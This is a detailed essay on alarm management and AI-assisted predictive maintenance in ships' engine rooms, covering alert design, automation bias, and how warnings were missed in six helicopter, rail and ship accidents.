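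Ships don't yet have an equivalent. In January 2026 the IMO began work on performance standards for alerts in engine control rooms, which it plans to finish by 2028, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)*. The marine engineers' institute IMarEST (2026) argued against copying the existing standard for bridge alerts. Somebody is always on the bridge, whereas engineers come and go, and they have to work out which of several connected machines failed first. Until the IMO finishes, an owner has to write suitable limits into the contract.

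### Repairing what causes the alarms

One of the researchers spent seven days on a cruise ship working through its ten most frequent alarms with the engineers. They dealt with six, and the owner later dealt with the rest. Some needed only a simple fix, such as topping up a tank. In the steam plant, somebody had fitted two valves wrongly, so their controllers did the opposite of what they should.

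Over six months, the first six items produced 101,925 alarms, about 21 per cent of the total, and the other four produced 121,600, about 27 per cent. Lloyd's Register adds these together and reports a cut of almost 50 per cent. But Schliemann-Haug and colleagues describe both figures as retrospective. The figures are counts of past alarms that the repairs would have prevented, which are weaker evidence than a count taken after the repairs. New alarms can also replace old ones, and this ship's top ten had already changed since the previous year. On another cruise ship, Lloyd's Register found that the same approach could cut alarms by 32 per cent in the first week.

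The exact percentage matters less than the method, which needed only ordinary marine engineering. ABS's *Alarm Management* suggests that AI could filter out irrelevant or redundant alerts. A filter might have reduced the steam plant's alerts just as much, but it would not have fixed the valves. An owner should make these repairs before adding a predictive system, which might otherwise learn from the same bad sensors and badly tuned controllers.

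### An alert that somebody can use

A predictive system adds few signals by comparison. Even the 350 false alerts a year in the earlier threshold example amount to about one a day, against some 2,500 alarms a day on the noisiest cruise ship. But a watchkeeper who silences 34 alarms out of 42 may silence the predictive alert along with them.

Alerts need their own list, without a siren. Under EEMUA 191, every alarm should have a purpose, a defined response and enough time for the operator to carry it out, but it should not come long before anyone needs to respond. An alert about a bearing with eight weeks left is too early to be an alarm, so the crew should handle it with the morning's work.

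The opposite mistake is to rely on an alert for a fault that could cause damage before anyone reads the list. Such a fault needs an alarm or an automatic shutdown. Under the process-industry standard IEC 61511, an alarm that counts as protection can't use the same sensor as the shutdown it is meant to make unnecessary, because one faulty sensor could then disable both.

#### Ranking by the time left to decide

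The list should start with the alert that leaves the least time for a decision:

time to decide = earliest likely failure − time needed for parts and work

| Alert | Earliest likely failure | Parts and work | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel purifier, worn gear | 10 days | 2 days | 8 days |
| Cooling pump, worn bearing | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Ventilation fan, worn bearing | 4 weeks | 1 day | Nearly 4 weeks |

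Alerts should be ranked by how soon the engineer has to decide what to do. A decision about a pump can be due before one about a fan, even if the fan may fail a month earlier. If two decisions are due at about the same time, the alert with the worse potential consequences should rank higher. An anomaly detector doesn't forecast when a part will fail, so its alerts need a default deadline for the first check, such as 24 hours.

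Suppliers may be tempted to mark every alert urgent. Under IEC 62682, about 80 per cent of alarms should have low priority and only 5 per cent high, and an owner could set similar proportions for alerts.

#### Grouping by cause

A clogged seawater strainer can raise the temperatures of the lubricating oil, the engine's cooling water and the generator's air at the same time. A crew that gets a separate alert for each may open three coolers before checking the strainer.

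PREVENT, the failure predictor that Rossi and colleagues tested on Fincantieri's compressed air system, includes a way around this. It links abnormal readings into a network using Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past values of one reading help to predict another. It then uses PageRank, a method from web search, to find the most central readings, and lists the three components with the most of these readings.

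A reading that helps predict another doesn't necessarily cause it, though. If the strainer has no pressure sensor, it can't appear in the network, and whichever temperature rises first may look like the cause. The crew should therefore be able to open the group and see when each reading became abnormal. The group also needs to reappear as a new alert if a different symptom develops.

#### One name on each alert

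If an alert goes to "the engine department", each engineer can assume that another has dealt with it. Each alert should go to one officer, normally the one who looks after that machine, with a deputy and a deadline for replying. If nobody replies in time, the alert should go to the chief engineer. Officers join and leave ships every few months, so the handover notes should list every open alert.

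### From the alert to the repair

Suppose the second engineer gets an alert on Tuesday morning because the cooling pump is vibrating at 3.6 and the model expects 2.4.

The crew's first job is to check the sensor, which may have come loose from the housing, have a damaged cable, or be stuck on one reading. The trend helps distinguish a loose sensor from bearing wear, because wear usually raises vibration over days or weeks, while a loose sensor can change the reading suddenly.

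Next, the engineer compares related readings, such as bearing temperature, motor current and discharge pressure, and checks the neighbouring pump. If both pumps are vibrating more, the cause may be the sea state or their shared foundation. A normal temperature doesn't rule out a bearing fault, because vibration rises before temperature does.

Then the engineer takes an independent measurement with a portable instrument, at the speed used for the baseline. Suppose 30 per cent of the system's alerts point to real faults. The portable check confirms 90 per cent of real faults but also wrongly "confirms" 5 per cent of healthy machines. The chance that the pump has a fault is then:

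if the check confirms the alert: (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 89 per cent

if it doesn't: (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 4 per cent

Four per cent is low enough to close the alert for a ventilation fan but not for the cooling pump, which was already worth opening at about 0.5 per cent in the earlier cost example. The engineer can reasonably measure again in a few days before opening the pump, but should keep the alert open until then. The calculation assumes that the two measurements go wrong for different reasons.

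The engineer then decides whether to open the pump now, schedule the repair, keep watching or close the alert. A decision to keep watching needs a date for the next measurement and a level that will trigger work, or the alert will end up being ignored.

The engineer writes the reason in the maintenance record in their own words, for example "Sensor bracket loose; tightened it; portable reading 2.5 at full speed." Somebody can check that statement later, which isn't possible if the engineer only picked "false alert" from a menu.

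Finally, the crew reports the outcome. Whoever opens the pump photographs the bearing and sends the finding to the people who maintain the model, even if nothing was wrong. If nobody opened the pump, the outcome should usually stay "unknown". Recording it as a false alert could make the system look less reliable than it is, and could cause a retrained model to miss the early signs of a real fault.

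### Dividing the work between ship and shore

| Task | On board | Ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | See every alert, including those closed ashore | Pick out likely sensor faults and compare sister ships |
| Checking | Inspect the sensor and measure the machine | Study long trends and vibration spectra |
| Deciding | Chief engineer decides on repairs; master decides on slowing or stopping the ship | Advise, order parts and arrange time in port |
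| Learning | Report what the crew found | Update the records and warn other ships with the same part |

A shore monitoring centre can save the crew work by removing poor alerts before they reach the ship. But if an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert, the crew may never know about it. If the centre sends the ship a short daily list of the alerts it closed, with reasons, an engineer can point out what the analyst missed, for example that the crew took a pump apart the day before and its sensor may be on the wrong bearing.

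The shore centre and the crew will sometimes disagree. Under SOLAS, nobody, including the owner and the charterer, may "prevent or restrict the master" from taking a decision the master considers necessary for safety of life or to protect the marine environment. If the shore centre wants the engine to keep running and the chief engineer expects a bearing to fail in a narrow channel, the master can slow the ship or stop. The rule doesn't help much with less urgent disagreements, such as whether to open a fan next week.

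The owner needs a written rule for ordinary disputes. It could let either side ask for another measurement and prevent either from closing an alert that the other still considers open. If they still disagree when the time to decide runs out, they should take the safer course, which isn't always the repair. Opening the only working cooling pump at sea may be more dangerous than running it gently to the next port. Both opinions should go into the record.

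Policies set ashore can also be worse than the crew's own. Lloyd's Register's researchers recorded bridge alarms on two sister cruise ships on similar routes. The ship using its captain's more relaxed navigation settings had about a third as many alarms as the one using the company's settings. The ports and traffic differed too, so the settings may explain only part of the difference. The researchers nevertheless thought that managers ashore tended not to check whether their policies worked on board.

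When the data link fails, both the ship and the shore centre need to know. The screen on board should show the time of the last assessment, and the shore centre should phone the ship after an agreed period without data, perhaps 12 hours. The crew needs its own copy of the open alerts, their deadlines and the baselines, so that an engineer can continue monitoring with portable instruments. When the link returns, the stored data may set off a batch of old alerts at once. Each alert should show the time of the reading that caused it, so that the crew does not mistake a fault that began days earlier for a new one.

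### What false alerts and quiet months do to people

Older experiments by Breznitz, and by Wickens and Dixon, suggested that people comply less with a warning system that often gives false alarms. Newer results are less clear. In one of the road-hazard experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether the system was more or less reliable. The paper also cites a simulator study in which false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

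Drivers have seconds to react and an engineer usually has days, so reaction times from these experiments don't apply to ships, but alerts to engineers probably lose credibility in the same way. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that a very early warning is more likely to look false, because the threat may disappear before anyone meets it. Predictive maintenance has a similar problem. An engineer who opens a bearing eight weeks before failure may see only faint marks and conclude that the alert was wrong, so the alert should describe what the crew can expect to find at that stage.

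Missed faults make crews less willing to trust the absence of an alert. If a pump seizes while the screen shows it as healthy, the crew has good reason to go back to checking every pump by hand. That takes time, but it may catch the next fault.

A system that is usually right has the opposite effect, because people check its output less. Researchers call this over-reliance automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the system didn't flag. On a ship, an engineer might replace a good bearing because the software recommended it, or walk past a leaking seal because the screen shows no alert.

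The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In an engine room, accepting a diagnosis may take one click, while rejecting it means fetching the vibration meter and climbing down two decks.

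Tiredness and workload matter too. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people had to resolve conflicts that automation had missed. They were 1.75 times less likely to succeed for each point their workload rose above their own usual level, and 1.40 times less likely for each point their fatigue did. They performed better when their trust was higher than usual, so lowering trust in general isn't a remedy. These results make broken nights on ships with unattended engine rooms more worrying, because the engineers who lose sleep also have to catch what the monitoring system misses.

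The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in. All four that found no bias tested experts on suitable tasks, and the studies that found bias among experts doing realistic work found much less of it. This is encouraging for engineers, although a short experiment can't reproduce the effect of watching a display that has shown normal readings for eight months.

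No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested marine engineers with predictive alerts. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent maritime study, surveyed 66 people, including captains, deck officers and students. Respondents looked at simulated collision-avoidance situations with and without an AI assistant's advice. They generally said the advice hadn't changed what they intended to do, and some worried about over-reliance and loss of skill. But the assistant always gave correct advice, so the survey can't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

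A shipowner could use the crew's own records to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes measuring it by counting how often wrong advice overturns a person's correct first judgement. In a training session, each engineer could diagnose 20 old cases from the records, see the software's answer to each and then decide again. If the software is wrong in ten cases, and an engineer first diagnosed eight of those correctly but switched to the software's answer in two of the eight, the rate is 25 per cent.

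The same order is useful in daily work. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing it. The alert could first show only the machine and the abnormal reading, then show the suggested cause after the engineer has entered an initial opinion. This would be tedious for minor equipment such as a galley fan, so it makes sense only for important machines.

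### Explanations and language models

Many suppliers offer explanations with their alerts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether right or wrong. Adding explanations didn't make the person and AI together more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

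According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. "Peak at 90 Hz, which matches outer-ring damage" meets this condition because an engineer with a portable analyser can look for the peak in ten minutes. A coloured chart of which sensors influenced the model is harder to use because the engineer can't confirm or refute it by examining the pump.

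Kalogeropoulos and colleagues explain their frigate classifier's results with short rules. One rule is that a high air temperature at the compressor outlet means the compressor is degraded. An engineer could check that temperature, but the rules come from a simpler model trained to approximate the classifier around each case, so they may not match the classifier's actual calculation. Two of the published rules also have identical conditions and the same result, "healthy", but different confidence values, 0.77 and 0.56, and an engineer would have no way to choose between them. The researchers expect such explanations to gain users' trust but did not test them on users.

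Language models can help the crew find the right page of the manual. Rossi and colleagues extended PREVENT with a module called REACT. When PREVENT predicts a failure, REACT takes the two to four most abnormal readings, looks up their descriptions and puts them into a question about the cause. It then searches the ship's manuals for related passages, and a language model uses these to write a troubleshooting procedure with links to the passages.

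The system was tested on eight simulated faults. A Fincantieri expert judged the procedures relevant and consistent with the faults, with one important exception. The answers didn't mention that, before the propulsion engine failures, the compressor had been getting worse and taking noticeably longer to recharge.

This is probably because REACT builds its question from the readings that are most abnormal when PREVENT predicts the failure, so a slow decline beforehand can be left out. Adding every abnormal reading made the questions too broad and brought back unrelated passages. The researchers plan to include how a failure develops over time, which seems the right fix.

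The links let an engineer check the procedure against the manual before touching anything. They wouldn't have revealed the missing compressor, though, because every linked passage about the engine could be accurate while the answer left out the page that mattered. An engineer should therefore look at the machine's trends over the previous weeks before reading the suggested procedure, and ask what else changed.

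One expert's opinion of eight simulated cases is also weak evidence. The test didn't compare REACT with an engineer using the manual alone, so nobody knows whether REACT saves time or improves repairs. For now it is best treated as a search tool whose answers need checking.

### When the engineer is really in control

Many suppliers say their systems keep a human in the loop, meaning that a qualified person must judge each alert before it leads to action or is dismissed. That person may still be able to do little more than click "accept".

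The engineer first needs time to check the alerts. If the system sends seven alerts a week and each takes 45 minutes to check, that adds more than five hours of work. An owner who adds the system without removing other work is in effect asking the crew to skip the checks. Lloyd's Register also found in the alarm-reduction work that progress depended on senior managers giving the crew time and resources.

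The engineer also needs the raw readings, the baseline, the machine's repair history and the model's known weaknesses, because a health score of 72 out of 100 alone doesn't give them enough grounds to dispute an alert. The authority to reject an alert also means little if accepting it takes one click but rejecting it means defending the decision to three people ashore. Both choices should require an equally short reason, and a chief engineer who opens a pump in good faith and finds it healthy shouldn't have to answer for the cost.

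Skill is harder to protect, because a good system removes the practice that maintains it. One of Jirak and colleagues' respondents feared that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic themselves. That is only an opinion, but junior engineers could similarly lose the habit of listening to a bearing or reading a spectrum. To stay in practice, the crew could measure several machines by hand once a month and write down their own diagnosis before looking at the software's. This may also reveal a drifting sensor.

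A test of how well engineers judge AI advice should include correct advice as well as mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that catching AI errors must be measured together with leaving correct output alone. An engineer who rejects all 20 diagnoses in a training session will catch every wrong one, but would be no use on watch because they would reject the correct ones too.

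All this assumes that the engineer can open the machine, which requires a standby pump or a safe time to stop, as well as tools, gaskets, a spare bearing and the master's agreement. On a ship with none of these, the engineer can only monitor and record the rising vibration until the next port. Owners should therefore check where and when the crew could open each monitored machine after an alert.

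## What investigations found about missed warnings

Accident investigators can take a failed machine apart and compare its condition with what the monitoring system recorded, which few trials do. They also interview the people who saw the data. The warning failed in a different way in each of the six accidents described here, which involved helicopters, a train and ships. These accidents don't show how common each kind of failure is.

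| How the warning failed | Accident |
|---|---|
| The fault gave no usable signal | Helicopter LN-OJF, Norway, 2016 |
| People found a sign of the fault but misread it | Helicopter G-REDL, Scotland, 2009 |
| The data showed the fault but the reviewer missed it | Helicopter G-WNSR, North Sea, 2016 |
| Readings rose but stayed below the limit until too late | Train derailment, East Palestine, Ohio, 2023 |
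| The monitor itself had failed | Cruise ship *Queen Mary 2*, 2010 |
| Alarms sounded but the crew did not correct the cause | Cruise ship *Viking Sky*, 2019 |

### A crack that shed too little metal

On 29 April 2016, the Super Puma helicopter LN-OJF was carrying oil workers from the Gullfaks B platform to Bergen when its main rotor came off. All 13 people on board died. A planet gear, one of the small gears that circle a central one in the rotor gearbox, had broken from fatigue. The crack started at a tiny pit in the gear's bearing surface and grew beneath the surface.

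The helicopter in the Turøy accident had two systems for detecting gearbox damage. A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) analysed vibration, and magnetic chip detectors caught steel particles from worn parts. Enough particles to bridge a 2.28 mm gap would have triggered a cockpit warning, but neither system gave one. Mechanics inspected the detectors six times during the gearbox's 260 flight hours on that helicopter, the last time about 15 hours before the accident, and found nothing. The Norwegian accident investigation board's *Report on the air accident near Turøy* (AIBN, 2018) found no malfunction in the detectors and no missed check.

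The detectors were designed for spalling, in which a bearing surface flakes away and sheds a lot of metal. This gear had shed only about 28 mm² of flakes before it broke up, and the maintenance limit for accumulated debris was 50 mm². In a test by the manufacturer, the chip detection system caught 12 per cent of the particles. At that rate it would have collected:

28 × 0.12 ≈ 3.4 mm²

The gear would have had to shed more than 400 mm² of particles to reach the limit. A single particle larger than 2 mm² would also have required action, but only if it had reached a detector. Investigators later found particles in the oil cooler, which had trapped them before they reached the oil filter.

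The manufacturer had started that test after the G-REDL accident in 2009, but it ran late, and people were still discussing the results when LN-OJF crashed. The manufacturer thought the system could detect ordinary spalling in time. AIBN did not consider 12 per cent adequate for a part whose failure could bring down the helicopter. The certification rules required chip detectors but set no minimum for how much debris they had to catch.

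Norway and the UK grounded the type within two weeks, except for search and rescue, and lifted their bans in July 2017. By then the manufacturer had withdrawn gears with one supplier's bearings, which had spalled more often. It also planned to shorten the life of the remaining gears and fit a magnetic plug that raised the capture rate to 50 per cent. It estimated that these measures gave a more than 95 per cent chance of detecting spalling before failure. The investigators were less sure, because a crack like this one might again shed too little metal to be detected. AIBN recommended minimum performance requirements for chip detectors, and gearboxes in which no single internal failure could be catastrophic.

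A learning system using the same sensors probably would not have helped, because the vibration data showed no abnormal trend. Detecting this fault, like detecting the loose wire on the *Dali*, required a different measurement. Researchers at Cranfield University had found that sensors inside a gearbox could detect damage better than sensors outside it, but they had little data and their equipment was not ready for service.

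The overhaul workshops had useful evidence, however. Fewer than 10 per cent of these gears lasted for their intended operating time, and the manufacturer did not routinely find out why. After the accident, it examined nearly 500 and found dents or tiny pits on almost all of them. A shipowner can likewise examine bearings that the crew replaces early, even if no monitoring system flagged them.

### A flake mistaken for plating

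*Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), written for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes the G-REDL accident, which involved a similar gear. On 1 April 2009, the helicopter was flying from the Miller platform to Aberdeen when the gear broke and the main rotor came off, killing all 16 people on board. This time a detector had caught a piece of the gear a week earlier.

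| Date | What the system recorded | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 667 chip warnings | Nobody saw them, because the data card had not closed properly and the ground computer showed no alert |
| 25 March | 76 warnings on the first set of flights and 94 on the second | Engineers saw the alerts, took the helicopter out of service and found a metal flake |
| 26–31 March | No chip warnings | Engineers checked the detectors at every return to Aberdeen and found nothing |
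| 1 April | Four chip warnings in the last minutes | The pilots did not know, because this detector had no cockpit warning |

The flake measured 2.88 by 0.8 mm and came from the bearing surface of the gear that later broke. The engineers decided it was silver or cadmium plating, which the maintenance instructions called "unimportant". Those instructions described the kinds of particle without pictures. The engineers also had a harmless explanation for the flake, because they had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and that job often left particles behind.

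A separate procedure required engineers to open the upper part of the gearbox if they found a particle on that detector. They didn't, largely because of a misunderstanding with the manufacturer. They had phoned its specialists about an unusual vibration trend in another gear and mentioned the particle they had found. The specialists believed that several particles had come from the lower part of the gearbox and that the engineers had already followed the procedure. The engineers believed the specialists knew where the particle had come from, so they assumed the advice in the follow-up email covered everything they needed to do.

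The vibration trend was an error in the ground computer. Jarvis and Sleight thought the engineers would probably have followed the right procedure without calling the manufacturer if the flake had been the only sign. The false alert had made the engineers think the problem was more complicated. The calculation for setting alert thresholds leaves out the harm done when a false alert about one part leads people to mishandle a true alert about another.

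After the accident, the manufacturer added colour pictures to the particle instructions and removed a ring of magnets that could keep debris away from one of the detectors. The operator began confirming technical phone calls in writing. These changes did not prevent the LN-OJF accident seven years later. EASA, the European aviation regulator, replied to criticism of the follow-up in *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway*, pointing out that investigators had not recovered the whole gear in 2009 and could not establish the root cause.

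The AAIB also asked GE Aviation to run its anomaly detection software, trained on a fleet of healthy helicopters, on G-REDL's data. In earlier trials, the software had detected problems better than ordinary limits did. It found nothing unusual related to G-REDL's failed gear, whose readings were well within the normal range for the fleet. The manufacturer then calculated extra vibration measures. Two of them had risen in the final weeks, but the manufacturer's experts said they would not have recommended maintenance because of these rises.

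Software that recognised metal flakes in photographs might have identified this one correctly, but nobody tested that. The procedure already required the engineers to open the gearbox whatever the flake looked like.

### Readings above the limit that nobody identified

On 27 December 2016, the health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) on a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter, G-WNSR, recorded several readings above the limit for a bearing in the tail rotor controls. An engineer downloaded the data that night and noticed an anomaly in the tail gearbox, but did not identify the readings above the limit. AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* attributes this oversight partly to how the system presented the readings.

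The next day the bearing failed, and the pilots lost control of the tail rotor as they landed on the West Franklin platform. The helicopter hit the deck hard, swung 180 degrees and stopped at the edge. All nine passengers and both pilots escaped unhurt, according to *It Shouldn't Do That* (Werfelman, 2018).

The helicopter's bearing failed 4.5 hours after the first reading above the limit, according to initial findings in an AAIB bulletin (2017). These must be operating hours, because the helicopter spent a night on the ground in between. An operator that reviews the data once a day may therefore get only one chance to find the fault. On a ship, a shore monitoring centre that checks each morning could miss a similar fault in a continuously running pump.

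The helicopter's manufacturer issued an alert service bulletin, and an emergency airworthiness directive followed on 13 January 2017, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Sikorsky S-92A G-WNSR, Wednesday 28 December 2016*. AIN's *UK S-92 Accident Investigators Recommend Real-time HUMS* (2018) reports that the investigators also argued for real-time monitoring. This would shorten the delay, but somebody would still have to recognise the warning, and a pilot who received it in flight would need to know whether to land at once or continue to base.

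The fault had already pushed readings above ordinary limits, so a better detection model was not the main need. Osborne reports in *HUMS Analysis Missed S-92 Tail Rotor Issue* that the investigators thought correctly identifying those readings could have prevented the accident. A learning system could have ranked them above less important anomalies, but it could also have added more anomalies to the same screen. A simpler safeguard would be to require reviewers to sign for each reading above a limit before they can complete the review. A shipowner could require the same before a ship leaves port.

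### Three temperatures before a derailment

American railways place detectors beside the track to measure the temperature of passing wheel bearings. On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train passed three of them before it derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. WHYY's *Here's the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment* gives these readings from the NTSB's preliminary report:

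| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing temperature above the air temperature | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 38°F (21°C) | None to the crew |
| Salem | 11 miles | 103°F (57°C) | Non-critical alert to an analyst in an office |
| East Palestine | 19 miles | 253°F (141°C) | Critical alarm to the crew |

When a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, 38 cars left the track, 11 of them carrying toxic chemicals. The crew had received no hot-bearing warning before the train reached the town, according to NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*.

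Good Morning America reported that the railway's rules did not call for stopping a train until a bearing reached at least 115°F above the air temperature, so the Salem reading was 12 degrees too low for a stop. The bearing was much hotter than that reading. Surveillance video showed it already on fire in Salem, according to Transport Topics' *Trackside Sensor Didn't Catch Burning Rail Bearing in Ohio*. Fortune (2024) explains that heat can take time to reach the outside of the axle, where a detector can measure it.

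The analyst who received the Salem alert worked at a desk that handled detector readings from across the railway. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) found that the desk's procedures and the number of staff on duty may have contributed to the accident. Ships could repeat this arrangement if early alerts went only to a shore monitoring centre and the crew received only the final alarm.

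A rule based on the trend could have given an earlier warning. Between the first two detectors the bearing warmed by 65°F in 11 miles, or about 5.9°F a mile. At Salem, a computer could have estimated how far the train would travel before the bearing reached 170°F, the industry's definition of overheated according to WPXI:

(170 − 103) / 5.9 ≈ 11 miles

The next detector was 19 miles away, so the estimate would have justified stopping the train. The estimate needs only simple arithmetic, but a rule based on it might also stop many trains with healthy bearings, so the railway would first have to test the rule on past readings. A learning system might reduce the false stops by comparing a bearing with others on the same train, and image recognition might have spotted the fire at Salem. Neither idea has been tested on this accident's data.

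At the time, the federal government neither required nor regulated these detectors. Roll Call (2024) reported that the NTSB recommended standards for them and rules on how railways respond to their warnings. The six largest railways promised to space detectors an average of 15 miles apart and adopt a common stopping limit of 170°F. Fortune doubted that either change would have prevented this derailment. The new limit would not have stopped the train at Salem, where the reading was 103°F.

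### A broken monitor on the *Queen Mary 2*

At 4:25 a.m. on 23 September 2010, as the *Queen Mary 2* approached Barcelona, an explosion in a switchboard room shut down all four propulsion motors and blacked out the ship. It drifted safely in open water until the crew restored power. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) published its findings in *Catastrophic failure of capacitor in aft harmonic filter room* (2011).

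The explosion began in a harmonic filter, which smooths out distortion in the ship's electrical supply. One of its capacitors, which store electrical charge, had been deteriorating. Sparks inside it vaporised the insulating fluid until the casing burst, according to the MAIB findings quoted in MarineLink's *Catastrophic Equipment Failures of VFD and HF Systems*.

The only system that could have warned the crew used a small transformer to detect uneven current through the capacitors, with an alarm at 400 milliamps and an automatic shutdown at 800. After the accident, investigators found that the transformer's windings had failed. This part of the system had given no alarms for several years, and MAIB thought it had probably not worked for some time.

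Nobody could have discovered the transformer's failure from the absence of alarms. Healthy capacitors produce little or no uneven current, so a working transformer would have given almost the same reading as a broken one. To tell them apart, an engineer would have had to feed in a known current and check that the alarm sounded. If the transformer was equally likely to fail at any time, a yearly test would have found the failure after about six months on average.

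The MAIB (2011) used the case to warn the industry that protection for critical equipment must be fail-safe and regularly tested. In a fail-safe design, a broken sensor or wire sets off an alarm or shuts the equipment down.

A learning system that relied only on this transformer would probably have treated its near-zero reading as normal. A separate measurement, such as the temperature of each capacitor, could have helped, although no test shows that it would have given enough warning.

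### Eighteen alarms on the *Viking Sky*

On the afternoon of 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost power in a storm off Hustadvika, Norway. It came within about a ship's length of running aground with 1,374 people on board, according to the full report by the NSIA, Norway's safety investigation authority. The crew needed 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors running again, The Maritime Executive reported.

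The diesel generators had too little lubricating oil. Seatrade Cruise News, citing the interim investigation, reported that the crew kept the generators' oil tanks 28 to 40 per cent full, while the engine maker recommended 68 to 75 per cent. As the ship pitched and rolled, the oil moved away from the pump intakes, the oil pressure dropped and the generators shut down. The ship had also sailed with one of its four generators out of service.

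The monitoring system registered 18 alarms for low oil level or low oil volume between 5:00 and 9:04 that morning, according to gCaptain's account of the interim report. The last came at least three hours before the blackout. The crew did not add oil, according to gCaptain's report on the final investigation. The ship's rolling may have made the alarms seem less serious, since oil moving around a tank can set off a level alarm that clears moments later.

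The Norwegian Maritime Authority gave a different account just after the accident. It said that the oil had been low but within set limits, and that the level alarms had not sounded when the ship started to cross Hustadvika. Only the ship's alarm records showed what had happened earlier that morning.

NSIA's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) concluded that the ship should not have left Tromsø in those conditions because the ship did not comply with safety standards. Its oil tank design also broke the rules. The investigators made 14 recommendations, including better monitoring of oil levels. The Norwegian Maritime Authority agreed that low oil caused the blackout but did not endorse all of the report's conclusions and recommendations.

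The crew could have found the problem before the storm by comparing the oil level with the maker's recommended range. A learning system trained on the ship's data might have made the problem harder to notice, because it would have treated the usual low level as normal. A model could still help estimate the true amount of oil while the ship rolls, but it should compare that amount with the maker's minimum rather than the ship's usual level.

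### Records to save after a missed alert

None of these six accidents involved a machine-learning monitor on a ship, so they can't show how often such monitors miss faults. Counting the investigations that blame one would not give a reliable rate either, because few ships have predictive monitoring and many missed faults lead to repairs without an official investigation.

Important evidence was missing even in aviation, where investigators have strong powers. On G-REDL, the flight recorder stopped early in the accident, probably because a crash switch cut its power. A second recorder held up to two minutes of data in temporary memory and lost it when the power failed. A ship's monitoring computer could lose much more in a blackout if it saves its readings only once an hour, so it needs battery power and should save data frequently.

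The AAIB also could not determine what G-REDL's engineers and the manufacturer's specialists had told each other, because there was no complete record of their calls. After the LN-OJF accident, the Norwegian investigators waited two to six months for some documents from the European regulator. The manufacturer offered to let them read sensitive design documents at its offices, which they found inefficient. An AI model supplier could also treat its software and training data as trade secrets, so the shipowner should secure investigators' access to them in the contract.

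Some of the evidence comes from the routine records that class rules already require. An investigation also needs the following:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Original sensor readings, including gaps, back to the last time someone found the machine healthy | Whether the fault produced a signal |
| The sensor, its cable and the results of its last test | Whether the sensor was working |
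| The exact model, its settings and the data used to train it | Whether the same readings produce the same result again |
| Scores that stayed below the threshold, and alerts that the software grouped or blocked | How close the system came to giving a warning |
| What each screen showed, and who opened or closed each alert | Who could have known about the fault, and when |
| Messages between ship, shore and supplier, with notes of phone calls | What each person believed and advised |
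| Other alarms at the time, and who was on duty | Whether anyone had time to investigate |
| The broken part, with photographs and its repair history | What failed and how the damage developed |

The broken part may be the hardest of these to replace. Investigators could not establish where the crack in G-REDL's gear began because a piece of the gear was still missing. After the LN-OJF accident, investigators recovered the piece where the crack started and could trace the crack's path through the metal.

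After a failure, the crew should make the ship safe and then copy the data before restarting or updating the monitoring system. The owner should tell the supplier to stop retraining the model and deleting old data. Somebody should also compare the clocks on the monitoring system, the alarm system and the shore computers with a reliable time source. If the monitoring system's clock is ten minutes slow, an alert that arrived after the failure could appear to have come before it.

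An investigator can then run the saved readings through the saved model. If the model produces an alert that nobody received, the problem may be in the data link, the screen or a rule that blocked the alert. If it produces no alert, an engineer should check the original readings for signs of the fault. If the signs are there, the model or its threshold missed them. If not, the ship needs another sensor or a physical inspection for that kind of fault.

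## Deciding what the owner, the crew and the insurer answer for

The records that let investigators explain a missed warning also help courts and insurers decide who pays for the resulting losses. Suppose an owner runs a shore monitoring centre for its cargo ships. On 1 June the centre receives an alert that a main-engine bearing on one ship is warmer than the model predicts. The same sensor produced two false alerts in April, so an analyst marks this one false and doesn't tell the crew. Loading begins on 8 June and the ship sails on 11 June. Eight days later the bearing fails, the engine stops and the ship drifts onto a shoal. Seawater ruins $2 million of cargo, a tug charges $4 million to save the ship and the remaining cargo, and the engine needs $3 million of repairs.

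English law governs many shipping contracts, and most of the decisions relevant to this invented case are English. They concern worn bearings, careless repairers and overlooked readings. None involves an alert from a machine-learning monitor, so applying them to such an alert requires an argument by analogy.

### Maintenance duties under the ISM Code

Under Clause 10 of the International Safety Management Code, which covers maintenance, the company that runs the ship must inspect it at suitable intervals, report any non-conformity and its possible cause, take corrective action and keep records. The company must also identify equipment whose sudden failure could be dangerous, which clearly includes a ship's only main engine, and take specific steps to make that equipment more reliable.

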